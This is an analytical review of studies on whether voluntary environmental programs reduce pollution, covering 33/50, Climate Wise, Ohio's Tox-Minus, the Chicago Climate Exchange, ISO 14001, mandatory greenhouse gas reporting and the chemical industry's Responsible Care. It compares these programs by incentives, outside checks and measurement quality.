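The Inspector General could not rely on what the programs reported, because eight of the eleven had weak data. Only 12 percent of the members of WasteWise, a recycling and waste reduction program, reported their results each year. Semiconductor companies sent their figures through a third party that removed their names, so the EPA could not check any individual company's claims. None of the membership agreements set a consequence for failing to report.

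The EPA objected that its methods were robust and that it had removed some members for not reporting. It also pointed out that US methane emissions were 11 percent below their 1990 level, but this national trend does not measure what the programs achieved.

The programs cost the EPA only about $11 million in 2006. That is about 9 cents a ton if they caused all of the 125 million tons of cuts reported for 2005, and about $9 a ton if they caused only 1 percent of those cuts, not counting what companies spent. A small effect could therefore have justified the budget, but the EPA lacked the data to show one. Program managers told the Inspector General that stricter requirements, such as specific reduction goals or checks on members' figures, would drive members away.

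## Programs backed by a regulatory threat, binding targets or outside checks

Some programs started without a disaster were backed by more than a pledge, such as a rule in preparation, a regulator's list of the worst polluters, a binding contract or an outside auditor. If free-riding is what weakens voluntary programs, these programs should have worked better.

### Metal finishers and a proposed wastewater rule

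Metal finishers plate, coat and polish metal parts, usually in small firms with a single plant. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on wastewater from plants that make or finish metal products. At the end of 1997 the agency and several trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program, and in 2001 the EPA proposed stricter limits.

Members committed to meeting seven goals by 2002, such as halving their water use and cutting their TRI releases of organic chemicals by 90 percent. Progress was measured from 1992, so members could count cuts they had made before joining, as under 33/50. In return, members got free environmental audits, technical help and interns to fill in the program's paperwork. By 2002, 550 plants had joined.

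The EPA exempted metal finishers from the proposed rule in 2003 because its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the shops that finish parts for other companies. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, report that the trade association hailed the exemption as "the achievement of a generation", which suggests that the association had taken the threat seriously.

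The same economists followed 199 plants, 65 of them members, in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009). They measured air emissions because almost nine in ten plants reported no releases to surface water. The same solvents, acids and metals can pollute both air and water, but the rule would not have limited air emissions.

In the raw figures, non-members' average emissions fell by 56 percent between 1995 and 2003, from 9,805 to 4,290 pounds a year, while members' fell by 7 percent, from 3,464 to 3,214 pounds. However, a few very dirty plants dominate the non-members' average, and if the comparison starts in 1996, the falls are 46 percent for non-members and 30 percent for members.

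To correct for self-selection, Brouhle and colleagues predicted how likely each plant was to join and tested whether plants with a higher predicted likelihood reduced their emissions more. The table converts their coefficients for total air emissions into the implied difference between a plant certain to join and one certain not to.

| Period | Coefficient | Standard error | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|
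| 1995–96 to 2002–03 | −1.34 | 0.90 | −74% |
| 1995–96 to 1999–2000 | 1.93 | 0.87 | +589% |
| 1999–2000 to 2002–03 | −2.97 | 0.83 | −95% |

The estimate for the whole period is not statistically significant. Its 95 percent range runs from a 96 percent cut to a 53 percent increase, so the program may have worked well, slightly or not at all.

The estimates for the two halves are statistically significant but too large to believe. They imply that joining first multiplied a plant's emissions by seven and then almost eliminated them. At most, they suggest that members lagged at first and did better later. Brouhle and colleagues think members may have tried harder once the EPA proposed stricter limits, to show that regulation was unnecessary. Alternatively, members' emissions may just have happened to be high in 1999 and 2000. Those years end the first half and begin the second, so a temporary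 peak would look like a rise followed by a fall.

Measuring the effect of the regulatory threat was harder because every plant in the study faced it. The economists therefore measured each plant's exposure as the share of its air emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. Plants that lowered this share also cut their total emissions more, whether or not they were likely to join the program, and this result is highly significant in every model. The average plant's share fell by 3 percentage points, which corresponds to a cut in emissions of about 9 percent.

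Brouhle and colleagues take this as a sign that plants were making themselves less vulnerable to the rule. But the share depends on a plant's own emissions, so other causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a plant emits 50 pounds of covered chemicals and 50 pounds of others, then cuts its emissions of a covered solvent by 30 pounds because the solvent's price rose. Its total falls from 100 to 70 pounds and the covered share falls from 50 to 29 percent, though the rule played no part. The evidence that plants concentrated their cuts in the covered chemicals is therefore stronger than the evidence that the threat caused those cuts. The method also can't detect any effect the threat had on all plants equally.

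The threat may also have influenced who joined. Among plants with data going back to 1993, those with a larger share of covered emissions were more likely to sign up. Belonging to the trade association mattered more, raising the probability of joining by 38 percentage points in one model. But association members tended to cut their emissions less than other plants.

### Ohio's letter to its biggest polluters

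Ohio regularly ranked among the most polluted states in the TRI, and the bad publicity led its environmental agency to start the Tox-Minus Initiative. In September 2007 the agency invited 100 of the state's largest polluters to join and gave them a month to reply. Forty-four joined, along with nine TRI plants that had not been invited. Each member chose its own five-year goal and agreed to report every year. All 53 reported for the first year, but only 42 did for the second.

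Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, studied 48 members and 264 non-members, including 48 plants that were invited but did not join. In a simple comparison, members cut about 525,000 pounds a year more than non-members after the launch. But when they also accounted for which plants had been invited, the invitation explained the extra cuts and membership made no significant difference.

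They put more trust in a model that matched each member with a similar non-member and followed both from year to year. The table shows its estimates relative to plants that were neither invited nor members.

| Group | Estimated change in yearly air emissions |
|---|---|
| Invited but did not join | −708,000 pounds |
| Joined without an invitation | −579,000 pounds |
| Invited and joined | −890,000 pounds |

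Among invited plants, joining therefore added about 182,000 pounds to a much larger cut that came with the invitation letter alone. The estimate for plants that joined without an invitation is based on only seven members.

A letter could have this effect because a plant's managers learn from it that the regulator has listed the plant among the state's worst polluters. Ohio did not threaten new rules, but a company might have expected them if voluntary cuts fell short. Such a company could reduce its emissions without joining, since the TRI would show the reduction anyway.

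If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the program achieved. Suppose that members cut their emissions by 30 tons each, invited plants that declined cut theirs by 25 tons, and otherwise similar plants that received no letter cut theirs by 10 tons. Comparing members with the plants that declined would suggest that the program achieved a cut of only 5 tons per member. Using the plants that received no letter as the baseline instead, it achieved 20 tons per member and another 15 tons at each plant that declined.

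An effect of this kind would also bias the 33/50 studies that used the EPA's first round of invitations as an instrument. If the invitations themselves prompted cuts, those studies attribute the cuts to membership and overstate its effect.

However, the Ohio result depends on the unit of measurement. When Griffiths and colleagues used logarithms, which compare percentage changes, they found that neither the invitation nor membership had a significant effect on total air emissions. They suggest that invited plants that did not join focused on cutting pounds of emissions because they had not set percentage goals. A simpler explanation is that the state invited its largest polluters, and the same percentage cut removes more pounds from a large plant. Between 2003 and 2012, average emissions fell by 69 percent among members, 63 percent among all non-members and 56 percent among the matched non-members.

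The estimates in pounds are also implausibly large. The average member's emissions fell by 694,000 pounds over those years. If the program caused 890,000 pounds of cuts, members' emissions would have risen without it, while other plants' emissions were falling.

A better test would compare plants just above and just below the cutoff for an invitation, since those plants should otherwise be similar. But the economists could not reproduce the state's list from the published emissions, and too few plants were close to the cutoff.

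Membership has a more consistent effect on chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act. Members cut these chemicals by more than non-members did, in both pounds and percentage terms. However, the percentage result is significant only at the 10 percent level and again depends on the seven uninvited members.

### Binding targets at the Chicago Climate Exchange

The Chicago Climate Exchange turned voluntary pledges to cut emissions into legally binding contracts. It ran from 2003 to 2010 and attracted more than 400 members. A member that missed its target could buy permits from others that had cut more than they had to.

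Members' power plants reduced their total carbon dioxide emissions compared with matched plants whose owners had not joined, even after allowing for each plant's earlier trend. But this reduction appears only when the sample includes firms that are not publicly traded. These firms may have responded more strongly to the contract, or the larger sample may have made a modest effect easier to detect.

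However, the plants made these cuts mostly by generating less electricity, and their emissions per megawatt-hour rose. For example, a plant might generate 1 million megawatt-hours and emit 1 million tons a year. If it cut its output by 20 percent while its emission rate rose by 5 percent, it would emit 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84 million tons, or 16 percent less. But if customers still wanted the other 200,000 megawatt-hours and another plant supplied them at the original emission rate, that would add 0.2 million tons, and total emissions would be 4 percent higher than before. A member can therefore meet a target for its own total emissions without helping the climate, just as a firm can meet an intensity target while its total emissions rise.

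The Carbon Disclosure Project asks companies to publish emissions information but sets no binding targets. Its participants' plants also emitted more per megawatt-hour, and they did not reduce their total emissions. The binding targets may therefore have had some effect on total emissions, the quantity they covered, even if members met them in a way that did little good elsewhere.

### Outside certification under ISO 14001

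To be certified under ISO 14001, an organization must adopt an environmental policy, set its own goals and review its progress, and an outside auditor must confirm that it has done so. But the standard does not limit how much a plant may pollute, and companies need not publish the audit results.

Potoski and Prakash, who theorize that audits discourage shirking, tested the standard in two papers from 2005. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* compared about 3,700 US facilities and found that certified ones complied better with environmental law. *Covenants with Weak Swords* found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than others. Both papers try to correct for self-selection by modeling the decision to seek certification. The benefits may still be small, since Coglianese and Nash put the average gain in compliance at one week.

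Some later studies are less favorable. Barla (2007), in *ISO 14001 certification and environmental performance in Quebec's pulp and paper industry*, found that certification made no significant difference to two of three measures of water pollution. Blackman (2012), in *Does eco-certification boost regulatory compliance in developing countries?*, matched certified plants in Mexico with similar uncertified ones. Plants that regulators had recently fined were more likely to seek a certificate, but certification did not significantly improve their compliance. The results may be mixed because an auditor can confirm that a management system exists without checking whether pollution has fallen.

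### Compulsory reporting of greenhouse gases

When the EPA ended Climate Leaders, it cited the mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Since 2010, facilities that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year have had to report their emissions to the EPA, which publishes the figures online. The program does not require facilities to reduce their emissions. About 8,000 facilities report, and they produce roughly half of US emissions.

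Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, applied difference-in-differences to 2,055 power plants between 2004 and 2018. Plants that had to report cut their carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour by about 7 percent relative to those that did not, or about 130 pounds for the average reporting plant. Other models in the paper give cuts of 4 to 10 percent. Heo and colleagues estimated a cut of about 2 percent for members of the voluntary Climate Challenge while the program ran, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and use different models.

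Federal agencies had already published power plants' emissions in a less accessible form, so the 7 percent cut measures the effect of making the data more visible. Plants owned by publicly traded companies cut their emission rates by about 10 percent and other plants by 6 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to shareholder pressure, but the gap was not statistically significant when tested directly. Outside the power sector, facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the EPA published the data, apparently because managers could compare their plants with competitors'. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect.

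Cheap natural gas may explain part of the cut at power plants. Gas became cheap relative to coal during these years, and coal and oil plants that had to report were more likely to switch fuels than those that did not. Yang and colleagues argue that gas prices cannot explain why a plant just above the reporting threshold would be more likely to switch than a similar plant just below it. But their main comparison also includes plants far from the threshold. Half of their yearly observations come from plants that generated less than 41,000 megawatt-hours, while the average is 1.3 million, so it largely compares big plants with very small ones.

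Companies could also avoid disclosure by shifting output and emissions to plants below the threshold. Among companies that owned both kinds of plant, emission rates at the non-reporting plants rose by 25 to 56 percent. Average emission rates across all of a company's plants did not fall significantly. This result was already in the 2021 working paper, but Yang, Muller and Liang gave it more prominence in the later journal version, writing in the abstract that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

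The firm-level data are too limited to establish that the cut disappeared. Companies with at least one reporting plant account for 93 percent of the observations, which leaves few others for comparison. In the model that controls for fixed differences between companies, the 95 percent range runs from a cut of about 7 percent to an increase of 24 percent. A cut as large as the one at individual plants is at the very edge of that range.

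Small plants can also absorb only a limited amount of a large company's emissions. Suppose a company's reporting plants emit 2 million tons a year and its one small plant emits 15,000. A 7 percent cut at the reporting plants saves 140,000 tons. A 56 percent rise at the small plant adds only 8,400 tons, and the plant would have to start reporting if its emissions reached 25,000. Companies may well have shifted emissions, but in a case like this the shift would cancel only a small part of the savings.

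Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues also studied the program at the firm level and reached a different result. Covered firms improved their emissions intensity more than other firms did, but they did not cut their total emissions more. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, argues that reporting rules should cover as many plants as possible, so that companies have fewer places to move their emissions.

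In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for 46 source categories, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), and it later postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports to October 30, 2026. Power plants would no longer have to report. The agency told Utility Dive that the program has "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". The cut that Yang and colleagues found at reporting plants is evidence against that claim, but Bauckloh and colleagues' finding on total emissions gives it some support.

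## Responsible Care, a program founded after a disaster

Programs started without a disaster have mostly produced weak or uncertain results, perhaps because firms take a pledge seriously only after a disaster has frightened them. We can test this explanation with Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry started in response to the Bhopal gas leak. If the explanation is right, its members should have cut their pollution more than other chemical companies did.

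### What members promised after Bhopal

In 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, and another of the company's plants, in Institute, West Virginia, leaked soon afterwards. The chemical industry expected stricter regulation. According to King and Lenox, the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Except near the plants, people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified the program in October 1989. Every company in the association had to take part.

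The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Managers also had to assess the risks of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the surrounding community, but the program set no level of safety that a plant had to reach (Coglianese and Nash, 2006, *Management-Based Strategies*).

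Each year companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the result. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but never did. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In 1992 a campaign group telephoned 192 of the members' plants and asked nine questions about policies that the program required them to make public. Only about 19 plants answered all nine, judging by the percentages in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). The association introduced voluntary peer reviews in 1996, but the reviewers did not measure emissions or look for violations of the law.

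The program may still have given the industry the protection it wanted. Barnett and King found that one firm's accident did more harm to other chemical firms after the industry's crisis, and that this harm shrank once the program existed. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members also received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, much as 33/50 members received fewer Clean Air Act inspections. A member could get both benefits without reducing its pollution, which made free-riding easy.

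### Pollution at members' plants

King and Lenox used the TRI to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, as were firms with well-known names.

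Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to what was normal for their branch. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that model estimates the effect only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that the program sped up members' progress, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

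The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn outsiders' attention to companies that had not joined. If so, comparing members with non-members understates what the program achieved, as a similar comparison may have done for Ohio's invitation letters.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It uses instrumental variables to deal with self-selection, including some based on the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, political pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the program would then cost Dow less, and if Dow joined, its Louisiana plant would become a member plant for reasons unrelated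 to Louisiana. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to the Louisiana plant.

They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent and its pollution relative to output by 15.1 percent. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so a 15.9 percent increase would cancel between three and four years of that decline.

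The size of this increase is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, covered 2,735 plants and found that members did not reduce their pollution intensity relative to similar plants. An increase of 7 to 9 percent appeared only in some versions of the model. In the draft's data, before statistical adjustment, members' average air pollution intensity fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. A few very dirty plants can dominate such averages, and members may have had more easy cuts left to make. Still, the conclusion that membership made pollution worse depends heavily on the adjustments.

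The two research teams agree that, after adjustment, membership did not lower pollution. Bhopal had given the industry a strong reason to improve, so the lack of a disaster cannot fully explain the weak results of programs started without one.

### Accidents at members' plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a very different result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Those plants had 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in the hospital. Employers must report such accidents to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency.

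Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, but they were also different kinds of plant. The economists therefore used a model to predict both whether a firm joins and whether its plant has an accident. The table compares the actual accident rates with the model's estimates for members' plants. Its middle row covers accidents such as fires, explosions and chemical leaks, and accidents in which inspectors found violations of safety rules related to the program's codes.

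| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Non-members, actual | Members, actual | Members, estimated without the program | Members, estimated with the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.12 | 1.59 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process safety or code-related | 0.74 | 1.19 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal | 0.41 | 0.57 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

According to the model, the program prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 percent. The reduction was 86 percent for accidents in the middle row. Both results are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the program had no significant effect on fatal accidents.

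The estimates cannot all be right. Every accident in the middle row also counts in the top row, but by the model's estimates, members without the program would have had 6.70 accidents of the narrower kind and only 4.31 of all kinds. When the economists instead matched members' plants with similar ones, they estimated a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members' actual rate was 1.59, so their rate without the program would have been 2.25, and the reduction would be about 29 percent.

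Another weak point is the instrument, which is the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consists of hazardous air pollutants. The Clean Air Act required firms to cut these pollutants anyway, so Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that firms with a large share could join at little extra cost. In their data, such firms were more likely to join. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), in a supplement to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, fitted a similar model to data from 1995 to 2004 and found that firms with a large share were less likely to join, although this result is significant only at the 10 percent level. If the share can affect joining in either direction, it is hard to be confident about why it does.

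The supplement also tests whether the program reduced accidents in later years:

| Period | Coefficient on membership | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 2005–2010 | −0.88 | 0.51 |
| 1995–2010 | −0.63 | 0.56 |

A negative coefficient means fewer accidents. Only the 2005–2010 coefficient is significant, again at the 10 percent level. Li and colleagues' 2014 paper also found no significant effect over the whole period. They suggest that the program worked mainly in its early years or that non-members later caught up. But the effect is not significant even in the table's first period, which shares seven years with the original study, so the original result may have been fragile.

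The evidence on accidents is therefore more encouraging than the evidence on pollution, but it is not strong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission recommended that the offshore drilling industry set up a program modeled on Responsible Care, before anyone had tested whether Responsible Care reduced accidents.

### After outside certification

King and Lenox concluded that a program like Responsible Care might need sanctions from "informed outsiders", such as the regulator that backed the nuclear industry's safety body. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported their findings, the program's defenders replied that it had already replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with third-party verification.

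The association approved outside certification for the whole program in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. One reason for the overhaul was the growth of government regulation, which covered 13 percent of the program's original activities in 1988 but 75 percent by 2002, according to a 2013 draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had helped the program "achieve its promise".

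Studies of the period after certification do not show such an improvement. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with other chemical plants before and after certification began. Certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Auditors confirmed that a company had a management system and was making progress, but the program still did not require a specific reduction in pollution.

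*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and also found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. But serious accidents are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect. In the 2014 version of the study, certification is associated with 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, with a 95 percent range from 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year between 1995 and 2010, so certification could have prevented half of their accidents without the study detecting it.

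### Sudden accidents and steady pollution

Members may have prevented accidents while failing to cut pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute this difference to accidents costing the company more than pollution does. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance and liability costs. Toxic releases mostly harm other people, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals on the TRI, so a company could often release them without paying for the damage.

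Accidents may also be cheaper to prevent than pollution. Managers can prevent some accidents by paying more attention to safety, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate, whereas reducing pollution often means buying new equipment or redesigning a production process.

The economists put the property damage from an accident at $26 million, a figure from studies of the chemical and petrochemical industries. At that figure, preventing 3 accidents per 100 plants would save an average of $780,000 per plant each year, and the smaller estimate from matching implies savings of about $170,000. These savings are probably too high, because some accidents in the data, such as falls, damage little property.

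Self-interest alone does not explain why members would do better than non-members, who also lose money when a plant explodes. Li and colleagues similarly argue that certification had no effect on accidents because all plants already have good reason to follow safety rules. Membership could matter only if managers had been overlooking precautions that were worth taking. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think they had, and that the program corrected this by making chief executives sign the annual reports and answer to their peers at regional meetings. The executives also signed off on pollution, but paying more attention to it would have revealed mainly costs.

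The founding disaster may also have influenced which promises members kept. Bhopal was an accident, and another one could have brought the whole industry back into the news, while a plant that released slightly too much solvent each year would have attracted less notice. The program's results fit this explanation and direct self-interest equally well, and one program is not enough evidence to distinguish them.

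Neither explanation implies that Responsible Care protects against the worst accidents. Most of Bhopal's victims lived outside the plant, so the harm fell largely on people outside the company, as it does with pollution. The accidents that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted were far smaller, and preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones. Elliott (2007) compared workers' injuries and illnesses at US chemical plants with the plants' major accidents from 1996 to 2000 and found only weak evidence that good everyday safety helps prevent major accidents.

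## What separates the programs that worked from those that did not

Responsible Care shows that the lack of a disaster can't be the whole reason voluntary environmental programs so often have little measurable effect. Members may also do little because they face no threat or reward, or because no outsider checks on them. Or the programs may have worked better than the studies could show.

The table compares ten programs on these points. All except Responsible Care began without a triggering accident. The ranges for Climate Challenge and Strategic Goals are 95 percent confidence intervals.

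| Program | Sponsor | Pressure at launch | Who set the target | Who measured the outcome | Sanctions | Best estimate of the program effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | EPA | Planned air rules, public register | EPA nationally; companies for themselves | Plants, through the TRI | None | Disputed: from no reliable effect to a cut of about 45% |
| Sustainable Slopes | Trade association | Proposed limits on expansion | No numerical target | Resorts themselves; campaigners graded them | None | No overall difference; a moderate effect either way is possible |
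| Climate Leaders | EPA | Weak | Each company, with the EPA | Companies, with EPA review | Removal, never used for slow progress by 2006 | No controlled estimate |
| Climate Wise | EPA | Weak after the energy tax failed | Each company | Companies; researchers used energy bills | None known | Probably under 5% either way, at most 10% |
| Climate Challenge | Department of Energy and utilities | Possible carbon rules | Each utility | Utilities, with department review | None | 2% cut in emission rate (5% cut to 0.5% rise) |
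| Strategic Goals | EPA and trade associations | Proposed wastewater rule | EPA and associations | Plants, through the TRI | None known | 74% cut (96% cut to 53% rise) |
| Tox-Minus | Ohio's environmental agency | Letter to the biggest polluters | Each plant | Plants, through the TRI | None known | No significant percentage effect on total air emissions |
| Chicago Climate Exchange | Private market | Unclear | Binding contract | Independent verifiers | Members had to buy permits if they missed | Lower total emissions in one sample, but higher emission rates |
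| ISO 14001 | Standards body | None specific | Each organization | Auditors checked the system, not the pollution | No certificate without an audit | Mixed: small gains or none |
| Responsible Care | Trade association | Bhopal, feared regulation | No numerical target | Plants, through the TRI; outside audits from 2005 | Expulsion, never used | Pollution: no cut. Accidents: perhaps fewer |

### A disaster

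Responsible Care shows that a disaster is not enough to make members cut pollution. Several studies found that 33/50 reduced emissions, which would mean a disaster is not necessary either, but other studies found no reliable reduction.

The somewhat better evidence on accidents is consistent with a narrower claim, that a disaster makes firms guard against similar events. But only one program in the table began with a disaster, which is too few to tell whether disasters help in general.

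### A threat or a reward

Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programs work best when mandatory regulation is a real prospect. Energy programs in Denmark and Germany give this view some support. *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, by Morgenstern and Pizer in Resources, summarizes case studies from a book they edited. Denmark refunded nearly all of an energy tax to energy-intensive firms that signed an efficiency agreement, and firms that broke their agreement had to repay the refund. Studies put the reductions at 2 to 8 percent, though the higher figure comes from a small sample. German industry made its 1995 climate pledge without a reward or a threat, and cement makers then improved fuel efficiency at about the same yearly rate as in the previous two decades.

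The difference between strong and weak incentives was still small. None of the energy programs had an effect of more than 10 percent, and 5 percent was more typical. Incentives had more influence on how many firms joined. *Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Coglianese and Borck 2009) treats a program's effectiveness as depending on both the number of participants and the average effect on each. The United Kingdom's climate agreements, which had strong incentives, covered almost 44 percent of the country's industrial emissions. A 5 percent cut at all the covered sites would lower industrial emissions by about 2.2 percent, compared with 0.2 percent if the program covered only 4 percent of emissions.

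Programs that offer generous rewards may still attract few members, because agencies tend to set demanding entry conditions for them. Coglianese and Nash call this the "participation paradox". The EPA's Performance Track promised members fewer inspections and relaxed some hazardous waste rules, but it peaked at about 575 of hundreds of thousands of potential members.

Many programs offer public recognition as their main reward, but customers may not notice it. *Skier and Snowboarder Motivations and Knowledge Related to Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Little and Needham, 2011) surveyed 429 visitors to Mt. Bachelor, an Oregon resort that had won the ski industry's environmental award. Only 9 percent knew that it had won such awards, and fewer than 20 percent said its environmental programs had helped motivate their visit. Up to 38 percent said they would come more often if the resort did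 more for the environment, but people who say this in a survey may not act on it.

Responsible Care is the clearest evidence that a regulatory threat is not enough to make a program work. The chemical industry expected stricter regulation, but the program's members still did not cut pollution more than other firms. Sustainable Slopes also began under a regulatory threat and shows no overall benefit, but that threat concerned expansion, which its charter did not address. The Strategic Goals estimate is too imprecise to show whether a threat is enough.

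Comparing members with non-members can reveal a threat's influence only if some firms feel the threat more than others. According to Penn State, a study of 8,670 plants in 11 industries found little average difference between 33/50 participants and other plants. Among participants, only major polluters cut emissions more than non-participants did. Regulators and campaigners have the most reason to watch these plants, but the plants may also have had more cheap ways to cut emissions.

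### Outside checks

Most voluntary programs have no explicit sanctions for free-riders, as Delmas and Keller (2005) point out in *Free Riding in Voluntary Environmental Programs*. Outsiders may not know which programs are strict. Darnall and Carmin (2005), in *Greener and cleaner?*, found four types of US program that differed in rigor, with little public information to tell them apart. A firm in a lax program can therefore gain some of the reputation that strict programs earn.

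A program's sponsor affects how strict its rules are. *Institutional Design of Ecolabels* (2020) compared 189 ecolabels on their environmental standards, their monitoring and what they require of firms that fall short. Industry-sponsored labels had the weakest rules, government labels had stronger ones, and labels from independent bodies had the strongest. The comparison did not cover whether firms that carry the labels pollute less.

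The broadest evidence on results comes from meta-analyses, which combine the findings of many studies. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) pooled 103 studies of 23 programs and found that programs with more rigorous governance improved members' environmental performance more. *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment* (Li, 2021) also found that differences in program design help explain why two decades of studies reached different results.

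These findings favor strict programs, but the number of studies makes the evidence look larger than it is. Ten studies examine ISO 14001 under the same basic rules, so they add little to a comparison of strict and lax programs. That comparison rests on 23 programs, which also differ in industry, pollutant and sponsor.

Strict programs may also attract firms that were cleaner to begin with. Toffel's *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (2006) found this among thousands of US plants that could adopt ISO 14001. It also found that plants improved further after adopting it, unlike members of the unverified programs that earlier studies had examined. This is some of the best evidence for outside checks.

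Responsible Care is the best evidence against outside checks. After the program made outside certification compulsory, Vidovic and colleagues found no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues found none on accidents, although their test could have missed a large effect. The auditors checked management systems and did not require any particular cut in pollution. The Chicago Climate Exchange had outsiders verify emissions, and its members' power plants may have reduced their total emissions, but mostly by generating less electricity. A check probably has to cover the harm itself to make much difference, and even then a firm may meet its target in a way that helps nobody.

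Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) are more pessimistic. In *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies*, a review of management research, they conclude that voluntary pressures alone are unlikely to bring significant improvement. They write that most studies of ISO 14001 find certified plants' emissions to be similar to or worse than those of other plants. But one of the studies they cite for this is King and Lenox's, which examined Responsible Care before that program had outside certification, so the review is weaker evidence against outside checks than it appears.

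### Poor measurement

Some programs show "little measured improvement" mainly because nobody could test them well. Climate Leaders appears to have had no controlled study. The EPA's Inspector General found that some Performance Track members had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average, and that many members missed their commitments. This is evidence of poor screening, but it does not show whether members would have done even worse outside the program, and the EPA had no data on non-members' trends for comparison.

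Research on certified "sustainable" goods has the same gap. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 relevant studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Six of those 14 found environmental or socioeconomic benefits. The credible evidence is mixed, and most of the studies cannot establish whether certification works.

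Poor measurement can't explain every weak result, though. The estimate for Climate Challenge is precise enough to make a large average effect unlikely, and the analysis of Climate Wise found that its effect was at most 10 percent. Economists also still disagree about the effect of 33/50, even though its data were better than most, which was one reason Vidovic and Khanna chose to study it.

### Why so few programs cannot separate the explanations

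Programs that differ in one respect usually differ in others too. 33/50 had a public register and the prospect of planned regulation, while Climate Wise had neither, so the register or the regulation could explain why there is more evidence that 33/50 had an effect. The difference in pollutants could also explain it, since firms already had a reason to save energy without Climate Wise. Morgenstern and Pizer add that the toxic chemicals 33/50 targeted can harm people nearby, while carbon dioxide acts globally.

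Coglianese and Nash describe an apparent success in Chile, where the government negotiated agreements with several industries to improve compliance with the law. Researchers credit fairly strong regulation, clear targets and deadlines, monitoring by trade associations, and sanctions. It is unclear whether any one of these would have been enough or all were needed. The industries' own associations did the monitoring, which suggests that outside auditors are not always essential. In Mexico, regulators turned to a voluntary program for tanneries because they could not enforce mandatory rules, and the same weakness undermined the voluntary program.

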